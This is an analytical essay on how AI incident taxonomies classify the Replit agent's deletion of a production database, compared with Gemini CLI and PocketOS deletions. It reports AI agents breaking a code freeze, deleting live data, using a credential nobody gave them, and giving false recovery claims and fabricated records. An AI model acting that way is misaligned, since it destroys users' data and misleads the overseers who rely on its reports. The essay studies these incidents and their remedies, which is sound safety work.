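The entry for incident 1152 still refers to 23 subdomains, although the repository now has 24. The database's taxonomy page omits subdomain 7.6, which covers risks from interactions between AI agents. This doesn't affect the Replit case, which involved one agent, but a model working from the older list could not choose 7.6 where it applied.

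In the paper and the AI Incident Database, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and 4.3 is fraud, but the numbers are swapped on the repository's website, which could cause mistakes. The numbers used in this case, 3.1, 5.1, 7.1 and 7.3, are the same in all three. Citing a subdomain by name as well as number is still safer.

Severity scores appear in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, a separate site from the AI Incident Database, whose entry has none. The tracker has an interactive record for each incident, with its causal and domain labels, the severity of each type of harm and a rating of the information's quality. Severity scores run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Most of the site's pages describe ten categories of harm, but its incident timeline mentions thirteen, so any citation of a score should include the version of the scale it came from.

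The tracker's labels and the database's labels both come from automated classification of the same reports, so agreement on incident 1152 would not be independent confirmation. Any difference would most likely mean that someone updated the model or its instructions between the two runs.

The severity score needs more caution than the labels. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a five-point scale. The two-step design could also cause an error in the Replit case. If the first request recorded the data loss as permanent, as the OECD entry does, the second would rate a permanent loss, without access to the reports that might correct it. Lemkin had his data back within about a day, so a high score for property damage or financial loss would probably be a result of this error.

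The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions, so the label for incident 1152 could change without new evidence about what happened on Replit. Anyone who cites the label should give the date they read it.

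## Checking the classification against other coders and similar incidents

A classification is more trustworthy if a second coder would reach it independently and if the same coder would label similar incidents the same way. Both checks give the Replit label only modest support. In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a test of how well human and machine coders agree, but it covered just ten incidents. Two similar deletions, one by Google's Gemini CLI and one at a company called PocketOS, have the same published MIT labels as the Replit deletion, even though the three agents behaved quite differently.

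### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative ran the pilot because a language model labels the incidents in its tracker and nobody routinely reviews those labels. Its researchers chose ten incidents, one from each of MIT's seven domains and a second from each of the three most common (discrimination and toxicity, malicious actors, and AI system safety). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately labeled each incident from the raw reports. They followed the same instructions as the language model and could not use anything else they knew about the case. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final set of labels, which the researchers used to score eight language models.

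Each incident received labels under five taxonomies. Three are MIT's domains, subdomains and causal factors, which have no natural order. The other two are ordered scales. One is the severity of harm, which raters scored separately for ten types of harm, and the other is the risk level under the EU AI Act, which runs from minimal to unacceptable.

For all five, the researchers counted exact matches, meaning the share of cases in which two raters chose the same category. On an ordered scale this is too crude, since a 2 against a 3 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4. For the two ordered taxonomies they therefore added quadratic weighted kappa, which squares the gap between two ratings, so a gap of three steps counts nine times as much as a gap of one:

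kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Both quantities are averages of the squared gaps between the two raters' scores. The chance figure is the average expected if the scores were paired at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

The two reviewers' kappa was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for EU AI Act risk level, or "fair" and "moderate" agreement on the usual scale. Their disagreement on severity was 69% of what chance would produce. The severity kappa may understate how well they agreed, because most incidents presumably cause no harm of most types, such as environmental damage. When nearly all ratings are the same, kappa can be low even if the raters usually agree.

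The models did best on the causal labels, where all of them beat the human baseline (the two reviewers' agreement with each other). Most were close to the baseline on domains, and those that fell short on subdomains missed it by about one incident. The EU AI Act was much harder, and four of the eight models had a negative kappa. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to suggest clarifications to the instructions. With all five of its suggestions included, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on every taxonomy. But this test used the same ten incidents that had guided the changes, so the result probably overstates how well the model would do on new incidents. The researchers plan to hold some incidents back in future.

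The researchers also ran each model three times on the same incident to test its consistency. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94% on average across the five taxonomies, and Haiku 4.5 the least, at 69%. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but a model that varies as much as Haiku 4.5 is a poor source for the label on any single incident.

### How little ten incidents settle

Suppose, purely for illustration, that two coders chose the same subdomain for 7 of 10 incidents. Their agreement in the sample would be 70%, but their agreement over many incidents could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty that works for small samples, has the limits

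(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of matches, n is the number of incidents, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so the coders' true rate of agreement could be below half or close to 90%. With 70 matches in 100 incidents, the interval would still run from about 60% to 78%.

The formula also assumes a random sample, but the researchers chose theirs to cover every domain. Only two of the ten incidents came from the domain on AI safety, failures and limitations, which contains the published Replit label. The hardest choice within that domain is between subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, and subdomain 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals. The pilot barely tested this choice. The database's machine labels put nearly every incident in the domain under 7.3, so two drawn at random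 would both be 7.3 about 94% of the time.

The strong results on causal labels should also be discounted, because exact match, unlike kappa, does not correct for chance agreement. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 958 of 988 incidents as post-deployment, 699 as caused by AI and 560 as unintentional. Two coders who picked labels at random in the database's proportions would agree on about two thirds of their causal labels.

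The human baseline is also flawed because the researchers compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the consensus, which is easier to match. If two reviewers agree on 7 of 10 incidents and settle the other 3 by adopting one reviewer's label, they match the consensus on an average of 8.5 incidents. A model that matches it on 7 meets the baseline but does worse than the average reviewer.

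The pilot gives some reason to expect that a second coder with the same press reports on the Replit deletion would choose the same domain and name AI as the cause, but almost no reason to prefer 7.3 to 7.1. Because it required one subdomain per incident, it didn't test whether coders would agree on the deletion and the false recovery claim separately. It also didn't cover Google DeepMind's areas or the International AI Safety Report's headings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative still warns on the tracker's main page that it has not completed a systematic validation study and that trends in the data are only indicative.

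Agreement between reviewers wouldn't prove a label correct. They could use only the raw reports, so if those reports wrongly described the Replit data loss as permanent, two careful reviewers would agree on the wrong severity. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) argue that some uncertainty is unavoidable when a database depends on incomplete public reports. They describe how coders using the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy mark which technical causes are known and which are only likely. The MIT label on the Replit entry has no such mark, so "unintentional" looks as certain as "post-deployment".

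### Gemini CLI: a misread command

Around 21 July 2025, a few days after the Replit deletion, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, destroyed files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was comparing it with Anthropic's Claude Code. Gupta had asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder, according to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025). The agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files.

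The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, a command that moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead. The agent therefore gave every file the same new name, and each overwrote the one before until only the last remained. Gupta found that the agent never checked whether the folder existed. When he asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the missing folder, found nothing, and described its own conduct as "gross incompetence".

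This deletion can be classified as a mistake under DeepMind's scheme with more confidence than the Replit deletion. The agent was doing what Gupta had asked, and if it assumed the folder existed, it had no reason to expect harm. Even if the failed command was a warning, as a strict coder could argue, overlooking it shows a lack of skill or care, and no one has suggested a goal that losing the files would have served. It is also simpler to decide whose intent counts here, because Google both trained the model and built the tool.

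The deletion is a reliability challenge under the International AI Safety Report. Tool use failure fits best, but there is more evidence of a basic reasoning failure than in the Replit case because the sequence of commands shows the faulty inference. Nothing suggests a loss of control. Under MIT's taxonomy, the cause is an AI, the loss is unintentional and post-deployment, and subdomain 7.3 is the natural fit.

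A coder can explain this loss without knowing the agent's motives. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to Gupta's bug report and to what is supposedly the full session record, so another coder could check the explanation step by step. The Replit push may also be explainable without reference to motive, but nobody has released the log needed to confirm it.

### PocketOS: an unrequested deletion

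PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a test version of the live system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the volume with a single request. The volume held the live data and the backups stored alongside it.

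Railway agrees on the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account and that the API carried out deletions at once, although users had 48 hours to undo deletions made through Railway's dashboard. Crane, who had created the token only to manage web domains, writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

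Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports an outage of more than 30 hours. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway then recovered the missing data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Both the PocketOS agent and the Replit agent confessed under questioning. Crane got the PocketOS agent's written confession, which attracted much of the attention, by asking why it had deleted the volume, and he doesn't report that it volunteered anything. The agents' responses differed in a smaller way. The Replit agent's first reply left out its own part in the loss, and nobody has reported a similar evasion from the PocketOS agent.

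The confession's content matters more for the coding. The agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, which would make the loss of live data a mistake in DeepMind's sense. But its reply opens by quoting an instruction never to guess, so it may have been repeating the word from that instruction, as the Replit agent repeated the wording of Lemkin's question. The claim has some independent support, since the agent was working in staging and had no apparent reason to touch live data.

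Two other facts don't depend on the confession, and they make misalignment more plausible here than in the Replit case, at least for the decision to delete. The agent sent a request called "volumeDelete", so it had every reason to know that it was destroying something, while the name of the Replit command, "db:push", gives no such warning. The agent had also gone looking for a credential that nobody had given it for this task. But DeepMind's definition requires harm, so the decision counts as misaligned only if wiping a staging volume would have been harmful, which depends on what the agent thought the volume contained. For the loss of the live data, "mistake" is still the better label, though with low confidence.

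The PocketOS agent's confession also overstates the case, because the rule it quoted covers destructive "git commands", which are commands to a system that tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway isn't one. Lemkin's freeze plainly covered a database push. The Replit agent therefore broke a clearer rule, although the PocketOS agent's step was more obviously destructive. A coder who calls PocketOS misalignment because the agent broke a rule has to say the same about Replit, but one who relies on the PocketOS agent's search for a token can classify the two incidents differently.

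Crane also mentions a Cursor failure from December 2025 that resembles the broken freeze more closely. A user told the agent not to run anything, and it acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A Cursor team member blamed a bug in how the product enforced its planning mode. The Cursor agent clearly had the instruction, while nobody outside Replit can establish whether the Replit agent had Lemkin's. Even so, a fault in the surrounding software explains at least part of the Cursor failure.

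Under the International AI Safety Report's headings, the PocketOS deletion is, like the other two, a reliability challenge and mainly a tool use failure. The agent had far more access than in Gupta's case, but no one has suggested that Crane couldn't stop it afterwards.

This incident is harder to classify under MIT's scheme. Subdomain 7.3 still fits, but 7.1 is a stronger alternative than it was for Replit. The cause is also debatable, because Crane blames "systemic failures" at Cursor and Railway and writes that this isn't a story about "one bad agent". A coder who read only Crane's post and followed the repository's rule of recording what the source presents as the main cause might well choose "human" or "other".

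The PocketOS incident also exposes a weakness in coding Replit's shared database as 7.3. That label relied on MIT's description of missing safeguards as a design oversight in an AI system, which fit because Replit supplied both the agent and the database. In the PocketOS incident, Railway supplied only the hosting, and its deletion interface is ordinary software. The same kind of missing barrier could therefore fall under 7.3 in one incident and outside the taxonomy in the other, only because different companies owned the parts.

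### Why the published labels are identical

The table compares the three deletions, leaving aside false statements, fabricated data and platform design.

| | Replit | Gemini CLI | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Mistake, low confidence | Mistake, fairly high confidence | Mistake for the live data, low confidence; possibly misalignment for the decision to delete |
| International AI Safety Report | Reliability: tool use | Reliability: tool use and reasoning | Reliability: tool use |
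| MIT, best-supported coding | 7.3; AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Same | Same, with 7.1 a stronger rival |
| MIT, published label | 7.3; AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Same | Same |
| Data recovered? | Yes, within about a day | No | Yes, within about three days |

The published labels come from the AI Incident Database's entries on Replit, Gemini CLI (the Japanese version, *インシデント 1178*), and PocketOS (*Incident 1469*). All three are marked as machine-classified.

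This agreement is partly due to similarities between the incidents. In each, an agent destroyed data while trying to get something working, and there is no good evidence that it expected the loss. But it is also partly due to the automated classification, which assigns 7.3 so often that three incidents picked at random from the domain would all have that label about 91% of the time. The matching labels are therefore reasonable evidence that the incidents belong in the same domain, but poor evidence that they had the same cause.

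Other parts of the records differ, in some cases because of the coder's choices. The PocketOS entry lists Anthropic, Cursor and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, as developers of the system. The Replit entry omits Anthropic, although Lemkin's agent also ran on Claude.

Coders can also draw the boundary of an incident differently. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines the accidental deletion of files with a security flaw that could let data leak unnoticed. A coder working from that entry could reasonably add MIT's subdomain for security vulnerabilities, even though the security flaw had nothing to do with how Gupta lost his files. Paeth and colleagues list hard-to-separate events as a recurring problem for incident editors. The OECD entry on PocketOS attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task", which suggests a misunderstanding,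 whereas Crane describes an agent that chose to delete something on its own initiative.

The comparison slightly supports coding the Replit agent's false recovery claim as an honest error. All three agents described the damage as irreversible, but the data was recovered in two of the cases. The PocketOS agent had reasonable grounds for this, because Railway's interface had no undo at the time and Railway itself couldn't tell Crane for over 30 hours whether recovery was possible. Agents may tend to describe a failure as total once it has been discovered, though three cases are too few to establish that.

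The incidents differ most in the damage they did. Gupta permanently lost his files, but during what he called a simple file management test. PocketOS got its data back, but only after car rental companies had spent a Saturday dealing with customers whose bookings they couldn't see. Lemkin was without a set of contact records for about a day. A severity rating could record these differences, but the pilot's two expert reviewers reached only "fair" agreement on severity.

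## Where the three classifications diverge and why

All three taxonomies classify the deletion and the false recovery claim as failures, without implying that the agent had aims of its own. They differ on the fabricated data and the shared database. They would also differ on the deletion if a log showed that the agent knew what it was about to destroy.

| Element | Google DeepMind | International AI Safety Report | MIT AI Risk Repository |
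|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Mistake (low confidence) | Reliability challenge: tool use failure | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness; AI, unintentional, post-deployment |
| False recovery claim | Mistake (moderate confidence) | Reliability challenge: hallucination | 3.1 False or misleading information; AI, unintentional, post-deployment |
| Fabricated data | Misalignment (low confidence) | Reliability challenge: hallucination, if the agent presented the data as real | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals, or else 3.1; AI, other, post-deployment |
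| Platform design | None of the four areas | No category; a contributing cause of the reliability failure | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness; human, unintentional, other |

### Where the differences come from

DeepMind distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by what the system knew. Its paper describes misalignment as a property of the AI system itself, so examining the model should be enough to find it. Recognising a mistake also requires examining the setting in which the model was working. The fabricated data and the deletion get different labels because the agent needed no outside information to know that it had made up 4,000 people, but may have needed some to know what a database push would delete.

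The International AI Safety Report's labels depend on whether a system did what its developer or user intended. Neither intended any of the agent's three acts, at least if it passed off the fictional people as real, so all three fall under the same heading and differ only in the kind of failure. How bad an outcome could become matters only for the loss of control heading, and nothing in the Replit case comes close to loss of control.

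MIT's labels depend on who or what caused the harm and on the harm's subject area. The deletion falls under a different domain from the false recovery claim because the deletion involves a system failing at its task and the claim involves false information, largely regardless of what the agent knew.

MIT's scheme is also the only one that covers the shared database, because it includes people as a possible cause and counts missing safeguards as a design failure. This combination is fairly common in the repository, where Slattery and colleagues attributed 16% of the risks in subdomain 7.3 to people acting unintentionally.

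One difference in the table comes from missing evidence rather than from the schemes. The fabricated data could fall under either of two MIT subdomains because Lemkin did not publish the full exchange, and a transcript could show which one applies.

### Changing one fact at a time

Several of these labels depend on uncertain facts. Each row below changes one fact, keeps the others the same, and shows which labels would change. The fourth row assumes that the agent repeated an error in Replit's documentation, and the fifth assumes that the same command reached only a development copy.

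| Changed fact | Google DeepMind | International AI Safety Report | MIT AI Risk Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| The freeze instruction had dropped out of the agent's context | Deletion stays a mistake, with more confidence | Deletion stays a tool use failure, with a better fit | Deletion stays 7.3 and unintentional, with more confidence |
| The agent's logs showed that it expected the data loss | Deletion becomes misalignment, unless the agent thought the data were worthless | No change | Deletion becomes intentional and probably moves to 7.1 |
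| The rollback had really failed | Deletion unchanged; no false claim left to label | Deletion unchanged; no false claim left to label | Deletion unchanged; no false claim left to label |
| The false recovery claim came from Replit's documentation | Claim stays a mistake, with more confidence | Hallucination becomes doubtful | Claim stays 3.1, but the entity becomes human or other |
| Replit had separated development and production | Deletion probably loses its label | Breaking the freeze is still a reliability failure | Label for the shared database disappears; breaking the freeze is arguably intentional |

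If the agent had lost the freeze instruction, the case would closely match DeepMind's description of how mistakes happen. The paper warns that a system working on a deeply nested subproblem may not know the constraints on the overall task, and a small repair inside a frozen project is such a subproblem. Some doubt would remain, since the agent might still have known that a push can delete tables. The case would also fit the Report's example of a working-memory failure.

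Whether the agent expected the data loss has the largest effect on the deletion's labels. Under DeepMind's scheme, an agent that foresaw the harm and went ahead was misaligned. But an agent can expect data loss without expecting harm. If it took the records for disposable test data, it could have expected to lose them and still have made a mistake. The agent could plausibly have believed this because, by Lemkin's account, it had been inventing people a few days earlier.

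MIT's intent label would change even in that case, because "intentional" requires only that the outcome was expected. The subdomain would probably change with it. In the tables by Slattery and colleagues, 49% of the risks in subdomain 7.1 are intentional and caused by an AI, compared with only 4% in 7.3. Multiplying each subdomain's share of all risks by figures like these gives the following approximate proportions of the whole repository:

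| Cause and intent | Subdomain 7.1 | Subdomain 7.3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, intentional | 7% × 49% = 3.4% | 9% × 4% = 0.4% |
| AI, unintentional | 7% × 7% = 0.5% | 9% × 48% = 4.3% |

Among risks that an AI causes intentionally, 7.1 outnumbers 7.3 by roughly nine to one, and among those it causes unintentionally, 7.3 outnumbers 7.1 by about the same ratio. These figures show how MIT's coders usually pair intent with a subdomain, which would help someone coding this altered case, but they aren't base rates for real incidents.

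If the rollback had failed and the data had been permanently lost, the deletion's label would not change in any of the three taxonomies. Only a separate severity score, like the one in MIT's incident tracker, would be higher.

If the loss had been permanent, the agent's claim that the data could not be recovered would have been true, and there would be no false statement to code. The OECD's entry on the incident describes the loss as permanent, so a coder who relied on it could still label the deletion correctly but wouldn't know that the agent had made a false claim.

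If the agent had copied the claim from a faulty Replit document, the cause would lie outside the system, much like the missing information in DeepMind's funeral joke. The Report's label would be harder to defend because an agent that accurately repeats its developer's documentation is arguably working as intended, although the claim would still fit the first edition's definition of hallucination.

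MIT's subdomain 3.1 includes AI systems that "spread" incorrect information, so it covers an agent that copies an error. The coder would change the entity to "human" if they thought the document's author was the main cause, or to "other" if they thought the author and the agent contributed equally.

If the databases had been separate and the push had emptied only a development copy, Lemkin would have lost little or nothing of value. DeepMind's definitions of mistake and misalignment both require harm, so neither would clearly apply. The incident would still meet the Report's test, which doesn't require harm, because an agent that changes a database during a freeze has failed to do what its user intended.

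With the data loss gone, MIT's intent label would apply to the forbidden change itself, which was arguably intentional.

Alternatively, the agent could have reached the live database despite the separation, perhaps by using a credential nobody had given it. The case would then look more like the PocketOS deletion, and misalignment and 7.1 would both be more plausible classifications.

DeepMind's classification thus depends the most on facts about the model's internals. MIT's intent factor depends on many of the same facts, while its entity factor depends on who was responsible. The Report's heading for the deletion is the same in all five cases. It would change if nobody had been able to stop the agent, for instance because it had copied itself to servers that Replit didn't control.

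The Report's label would be the same whether the agent forgot the freeze or knowingly destroyed the data. That is useful here because the logs are missing, but it also means that readers can learn little from the label about what happened.

No label in the three schemes depends on whether Lemkin got his data back. The Report has a severity threshold, but it concerns control over the AI system, not lost data.

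### Mappings by the schemes' own authors

None of the three taxonomies' developers appears to have published a full table showing how the categories correspond. MIT's repository comes closest, because its team classifies risks from other people's documents under its own categories.

The repository has no rows from DeepMind's paper, and so no official coding of "mistakes". The paper came out in April 2025, just after the cut-off for the 65 documents that Slattery and colleagues analysed, and it isn't among the nine frameworks that the MIT AI Risk Initiative added that December. The repository includes other work from DeepMind, but only documents that focus mainly on classifying risks qualify, and most of this paper is about mitigations.

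One of the nine additions, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, is a fairly close substitute. It divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks. DeepMind's blog post calls mistakes "accidents", so the codes given to the Shanghai framework's accident rows would be the best available precedent. Anyone can look them up in the repository's public database, which links each row to its source.

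The repository includes two versions of the International AI Safety Report. Slattery and colleagues coded the first full edition, from January 2025, to 11 subdomains, including 7.1 and 7.3. Their published table lists subdomains by document, not by chapter. Subdomain 7.3 probably corresponds to the chapter on reliability and 7.1 to the one on loss of control, because the other nine have obvious counterparts elsewhere in that edition, such as bias, privacy and copyright.

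The Report's first edition treats hallucination as a reliability issue, yet none of its risks are mapped to MIT's subdomain 3.1, on false information. MIT's coder seems to have put all of reliability under 7.3. Translating the Report's label for the false recovery claim in the Replit case through this mapping would give 7.3, while applying MIT's definitions directly gives 3.1. The direct coding is better because the recovery claim is a single false statement, whereas the MIT team was sorting a broad topic.

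The coding of the May 2024 interim report differs again. It includes 7.1 and 5.1 (overreliance and unsafe use), but not 7.3. One possible reason is that unreliability can look like either a system's limitation or a user's misconception about what it can do, and the first full edition discusses both.

The difference may also result from individual judgement. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), a single author extracts and codes the risks in each update and consults the team about unclear ones. Both versions of the Report entered the repository through such updates. The 2026 edition, the right one for the Replit case, came out after the latest additions and has no MIT coding yet.

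DeepMind's paper lists "unintentional active loss of control" as an example of misalignment, citing the interim report. MIT's coding places loss of control in 7.1. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that the International AI Safety Report cites the Initiative's resources, but a citation doesn't establish that any two categories match.

### Do the schemes answer different questions?

The three schemes may not conflict. The Replit deletion can be a mistake, a reliability challenge and an unintentional failure of capability, just as the same injury can be accidental, a fracture and work-related.

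MIT's method gives this view some support. Slattery and colleagues, who built separate taxonomies for causes and hazards, describe such frameworks as different "lenses", each revealing some aspects of AI risk and obscuring others. DeepMind's areas mostly resemble MIT's causal factors, while the Report's list of reliability failures is closer to MIT's subdomains.

Labels in the same row conflict only if they couldn't all be true at once. The labels for the deletion clearly could, as could those for the false recovery claim. DeepMind's scheme has no label for the shared database, but that gap doesn't imply that the design was sound. The fabricated data can be both misalignment and a hallucination, since the Report's definition of hallucination doesn't depend on what the system believed. The only incompatible labels are DeepMind's "misalignment" and MIT's fallback, 3.1. They apply to different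 versions of the facts, since 3.1 covers information that an AI spreads "inadvertently".

The taxonomies' different questions explain almost all the divergence in the table. They explain less about how the classifications would change if the facts were different, because the questions overlap. DeepMind's test of knowledge and MIT's test of intent both concern what the agent could foresee, but they use different thresholds.

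Suppose the agent ran the push out of a trained habit of fixing problems immediately, without foreseeing any loss. The deletion would be misaligned on DeepMind's broadest reading of "know", but unintentional in MIT's terms. Both labels could be correct under their own definitions, but a reader would naturally take "misaligned" to mean that the agent knew and "unintentional" to mean that it didn't.

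Unlike DeepMind and MIT, the Report draws its main distinction by whether people have lost control of the AI. The taxonomies' own cross-references link loss of control with misalignment and 7.1, which seems to leave reliability paired with mistakes and 7.3. That pairing works for the deletion as coded here, but it fails for an agent that knowingly destroys data and can still be switched off. DeepMind would call that misalignment, and MIT's coders would probably choose 7.1, but the Report would still file it under reliability because nobody has lost control.

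The Report and MIT also use the word "misaligned" more loosely than DeepMind does. By either of their standards, the deletion could count as misaligned even though it is a mistake in DeepMind's sense. Two people who agree on everything the agent did and knew could therefore still disagree about whether it was misaligned.

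## What each classification suggests should be fixed or counted

Replit's main fix was to put live data in a separate database, which would probably have prevented this deletion whether the agent made a mistake or was misaligned. The classification matters more after that fix, because it affects whether anyone also fixes an agent that ignores instructions and gives false reports, and which statistics include the incident.

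### Remedies attached to each label

Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, so their first remedy is to make AI systems more capable. For Replit, that would mean an agent that could work out what a database push would delete. They list three more remedies for cases where developers need greater assurance against severe harm:

- **Avoiding extreme stakes.** Governments or developers can keep AI out of settings where a few wrong actions could cause severe harm. The paper's example is the agreement between the US and Chinese leaders that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
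- **Shields.** A separate system checks each action before the AI carries it out. An AI that managed cooling in data centres had a shield that kept it within safe operating limits.
- **Staged deployment.** Developers start in low-stakes settings and move to riskier ones as they find and fix problems, as makers of self-driving cars do.

A shield is the closest match to what Lemkin needed. When the agent proposed a command, a separate program would check whether it could remove data and, if so, block it or ask the user. This doesn't require a theory of the agent's motives. But the shield would need to compare the database's structure before and after the change, because "db:push" is only the name of a script and reading it would not show what the script does.

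For misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence. The first is better oversight during training, so that developers reward only behaviour they would endorse if they had all the information available to the model. The second is access controls and monitoring, which limit the damage if training fails. They point out that the first doesn't address harm the system didn't foresee. If the Replit agent believed the tables were already empty, even a perfect account of its reasoning would have shown that it was breaking the code freeze, but not that data would be lost.

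The two lists of remedies overlap, since a shield and an access control could each have stopped the push. They differ in priority because the paper's plan leaves out mistakes, on the grounds that they are unlikely to cause severe harm. Classifying the Replit deletion as a mistake therefore leads to a short list of remedies and no research programme, while classifying it as misalignment leads to most of the paper's technical work.

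The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it has no official remedy for a reliability challenge. The 2026 edition does point to sandboxed pilots (trials cut off from anything valuable), monitoring of the tools an agent uses, and transparency. It treats liability for agents' errors as unsettled. Monitoring would have been especially useful here, because a published record of the agent's commands and context would answer most of the open questions about the deletion, even if it had come too late to save the data.

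MIT's subdomain 7.3 lists missing technical safeguards as one cause, so unlike the label "mistake", it directly suggests fixing the shared database. Subdomain 7.1 suggests fixing the training problems behind unwanted goals, much as DeepMind's misalignment label does.

### What Replit promised and what it shipped

Masad announced Replit's changes within about three days of the deletion. The most important one separated development and production databases. Digital Watch reported that the split applied to all new apps and that developers had to move changes into the production database by hand. Replit made its new database generally available on 5 December (Replit, 2025).

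Replit has clearly now separated the development database from the production database. Its documentation, as of early December 2026, states that the agent "is not able to modify the production database". The agent can usually read production data, but only through a read-only copy. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies the structural changes from the development database to the production database. Before doing so, it flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval.

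An agent can no longer empty live tables with one push, but it can still delete a table in development, and the live table will also be deleted if the user approves. That approval step protects a user who understands the warning, but someone like Lemkin, who was building an app without handling the database himself, might approve a change because the agent said it was needed.

A larger gap exists before an app is first published, because Replit creates the production database when the user publishes. Until then, any real records are in the development database, which the agent can change. Lemkin's app was unfinished. If he had not yet published it, today's arrangement would not have kept the agent away from his contacts. SaaStr concluded that separation would have prevented the deletion "entirely", but this is true only if the contacts would have been in a production database by then.

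The restriction also seems to cover only the production database that Replit manages. An app can use an outside database and store the connection details in its secrets, which Replit suggests asking the agent to check. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

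The improvements to restoring data are harder to verify, since a rollback already worked for Lemkin. SaaStr wrote that Replit's checkpoints now covered the database, the workspace and the conversation with the agent, and that users could restore them with one click. Replit's current documentation also gives users seven days to ask support to recover a production database they removed by mistake. SaaStr reported that the agent could now access Replit's internal documents, but only presumed that it would now describe recovery correctly, and nobody seems to have published a test of that.

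Masad had promised only a mode for discussing plans, but Tom's Hardware took his promise to mean that a code freeze should "actually stick" in future. Replit released the planning mode on 5 September (Replit, 2025). In the spring of 2026, Replit's *Plan Mode* still described it as a way to plan "without changing your app's code or data".

By November 2026, Replit's documentation said the agent plans "without a separate mode". According to the documentation, users can type an optional shortcut, and they should tell the agent explicitly if they want a plan without any changes. The documentation doesn't explain whether the shortcut blocks changes by technical means. If the shortcut doesn't, users who want the agent to leave their app's code alone still have to rely on it following an instruction, as Lemkin did.

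| Promise in July 2025 | State by late 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | Shipped | Records in an unpublished app; outside databases; changes the user approves without understanding them |
| Easier restoring | Shipped, according to SaaStr | Works only after a loss, and only if the user knows about it |
| Access to internal documents | Shipped, according to SaaStr | False reports on other subjects |
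| Planning-only mode | Shipped in September 2025; no longer a separate mode in the documentation | Enforcing a freeze |

### Whether the label matters if the repair is the same

The dispute over labels is arguably pointless. An agent that can't write to the live database can't delete it, whether by mistake or on purpose. An engineer can build that barrier without settling what the agent knew, and Replit did so without publishing a post-mortem. Good backups also work regardless of the agent's motive. Vanlightly, a software blogger who discusses the Replit and Gemini CLI cases together, concludes that recovery should be "a first-class concern" because the agents broke something and failed to repair it.

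This argument is mostly right about the deletion. A company with a week for repairs should separate its development and production databases before it investigates why the agent acted as it did.

But the barrier prevents one kind of harm without changing the agent's behaviour. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, and it made changes anyway. Even with separate databases, it could still break the freeze and overwrite a week of work on the app's code. After seeing Replit's repairs, SaaStr wrote that the planning mode "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes" and that the problem remained on all vibe coding platforms.

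False reporting also remains largely unaddressed. Better documents may correct the agent's answers about rollbacks, if missing documents caused its wrong answer, but they wouldn't stop an agent from reporting that a failed test had passed or from filling an app with invented people. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent. That is sensible, but it leaves the checking to the user, who chose vibe coding partly to avoid such work.

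Separating test and live environments can also fail to protect live data. The PocketOS agent was working in a separate test environment and still deleted live data, using a credential it had found. A developer who had classified the Replit deletion as a mistake might have only separated the environments, while one who took misalignment seriously would have treated the agent as an untrusted insider and asked which credentials it could find.

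The label also helps predict which further repairs will work. If agents destroy data because they lack information, supplying that information should help. In the reruns by Wang and colleagues, a note spelling out the consequence did help Claude Sonnet 4.6, but some other models went ahead even after a clear warning, and more documentation won't do much for models like those.

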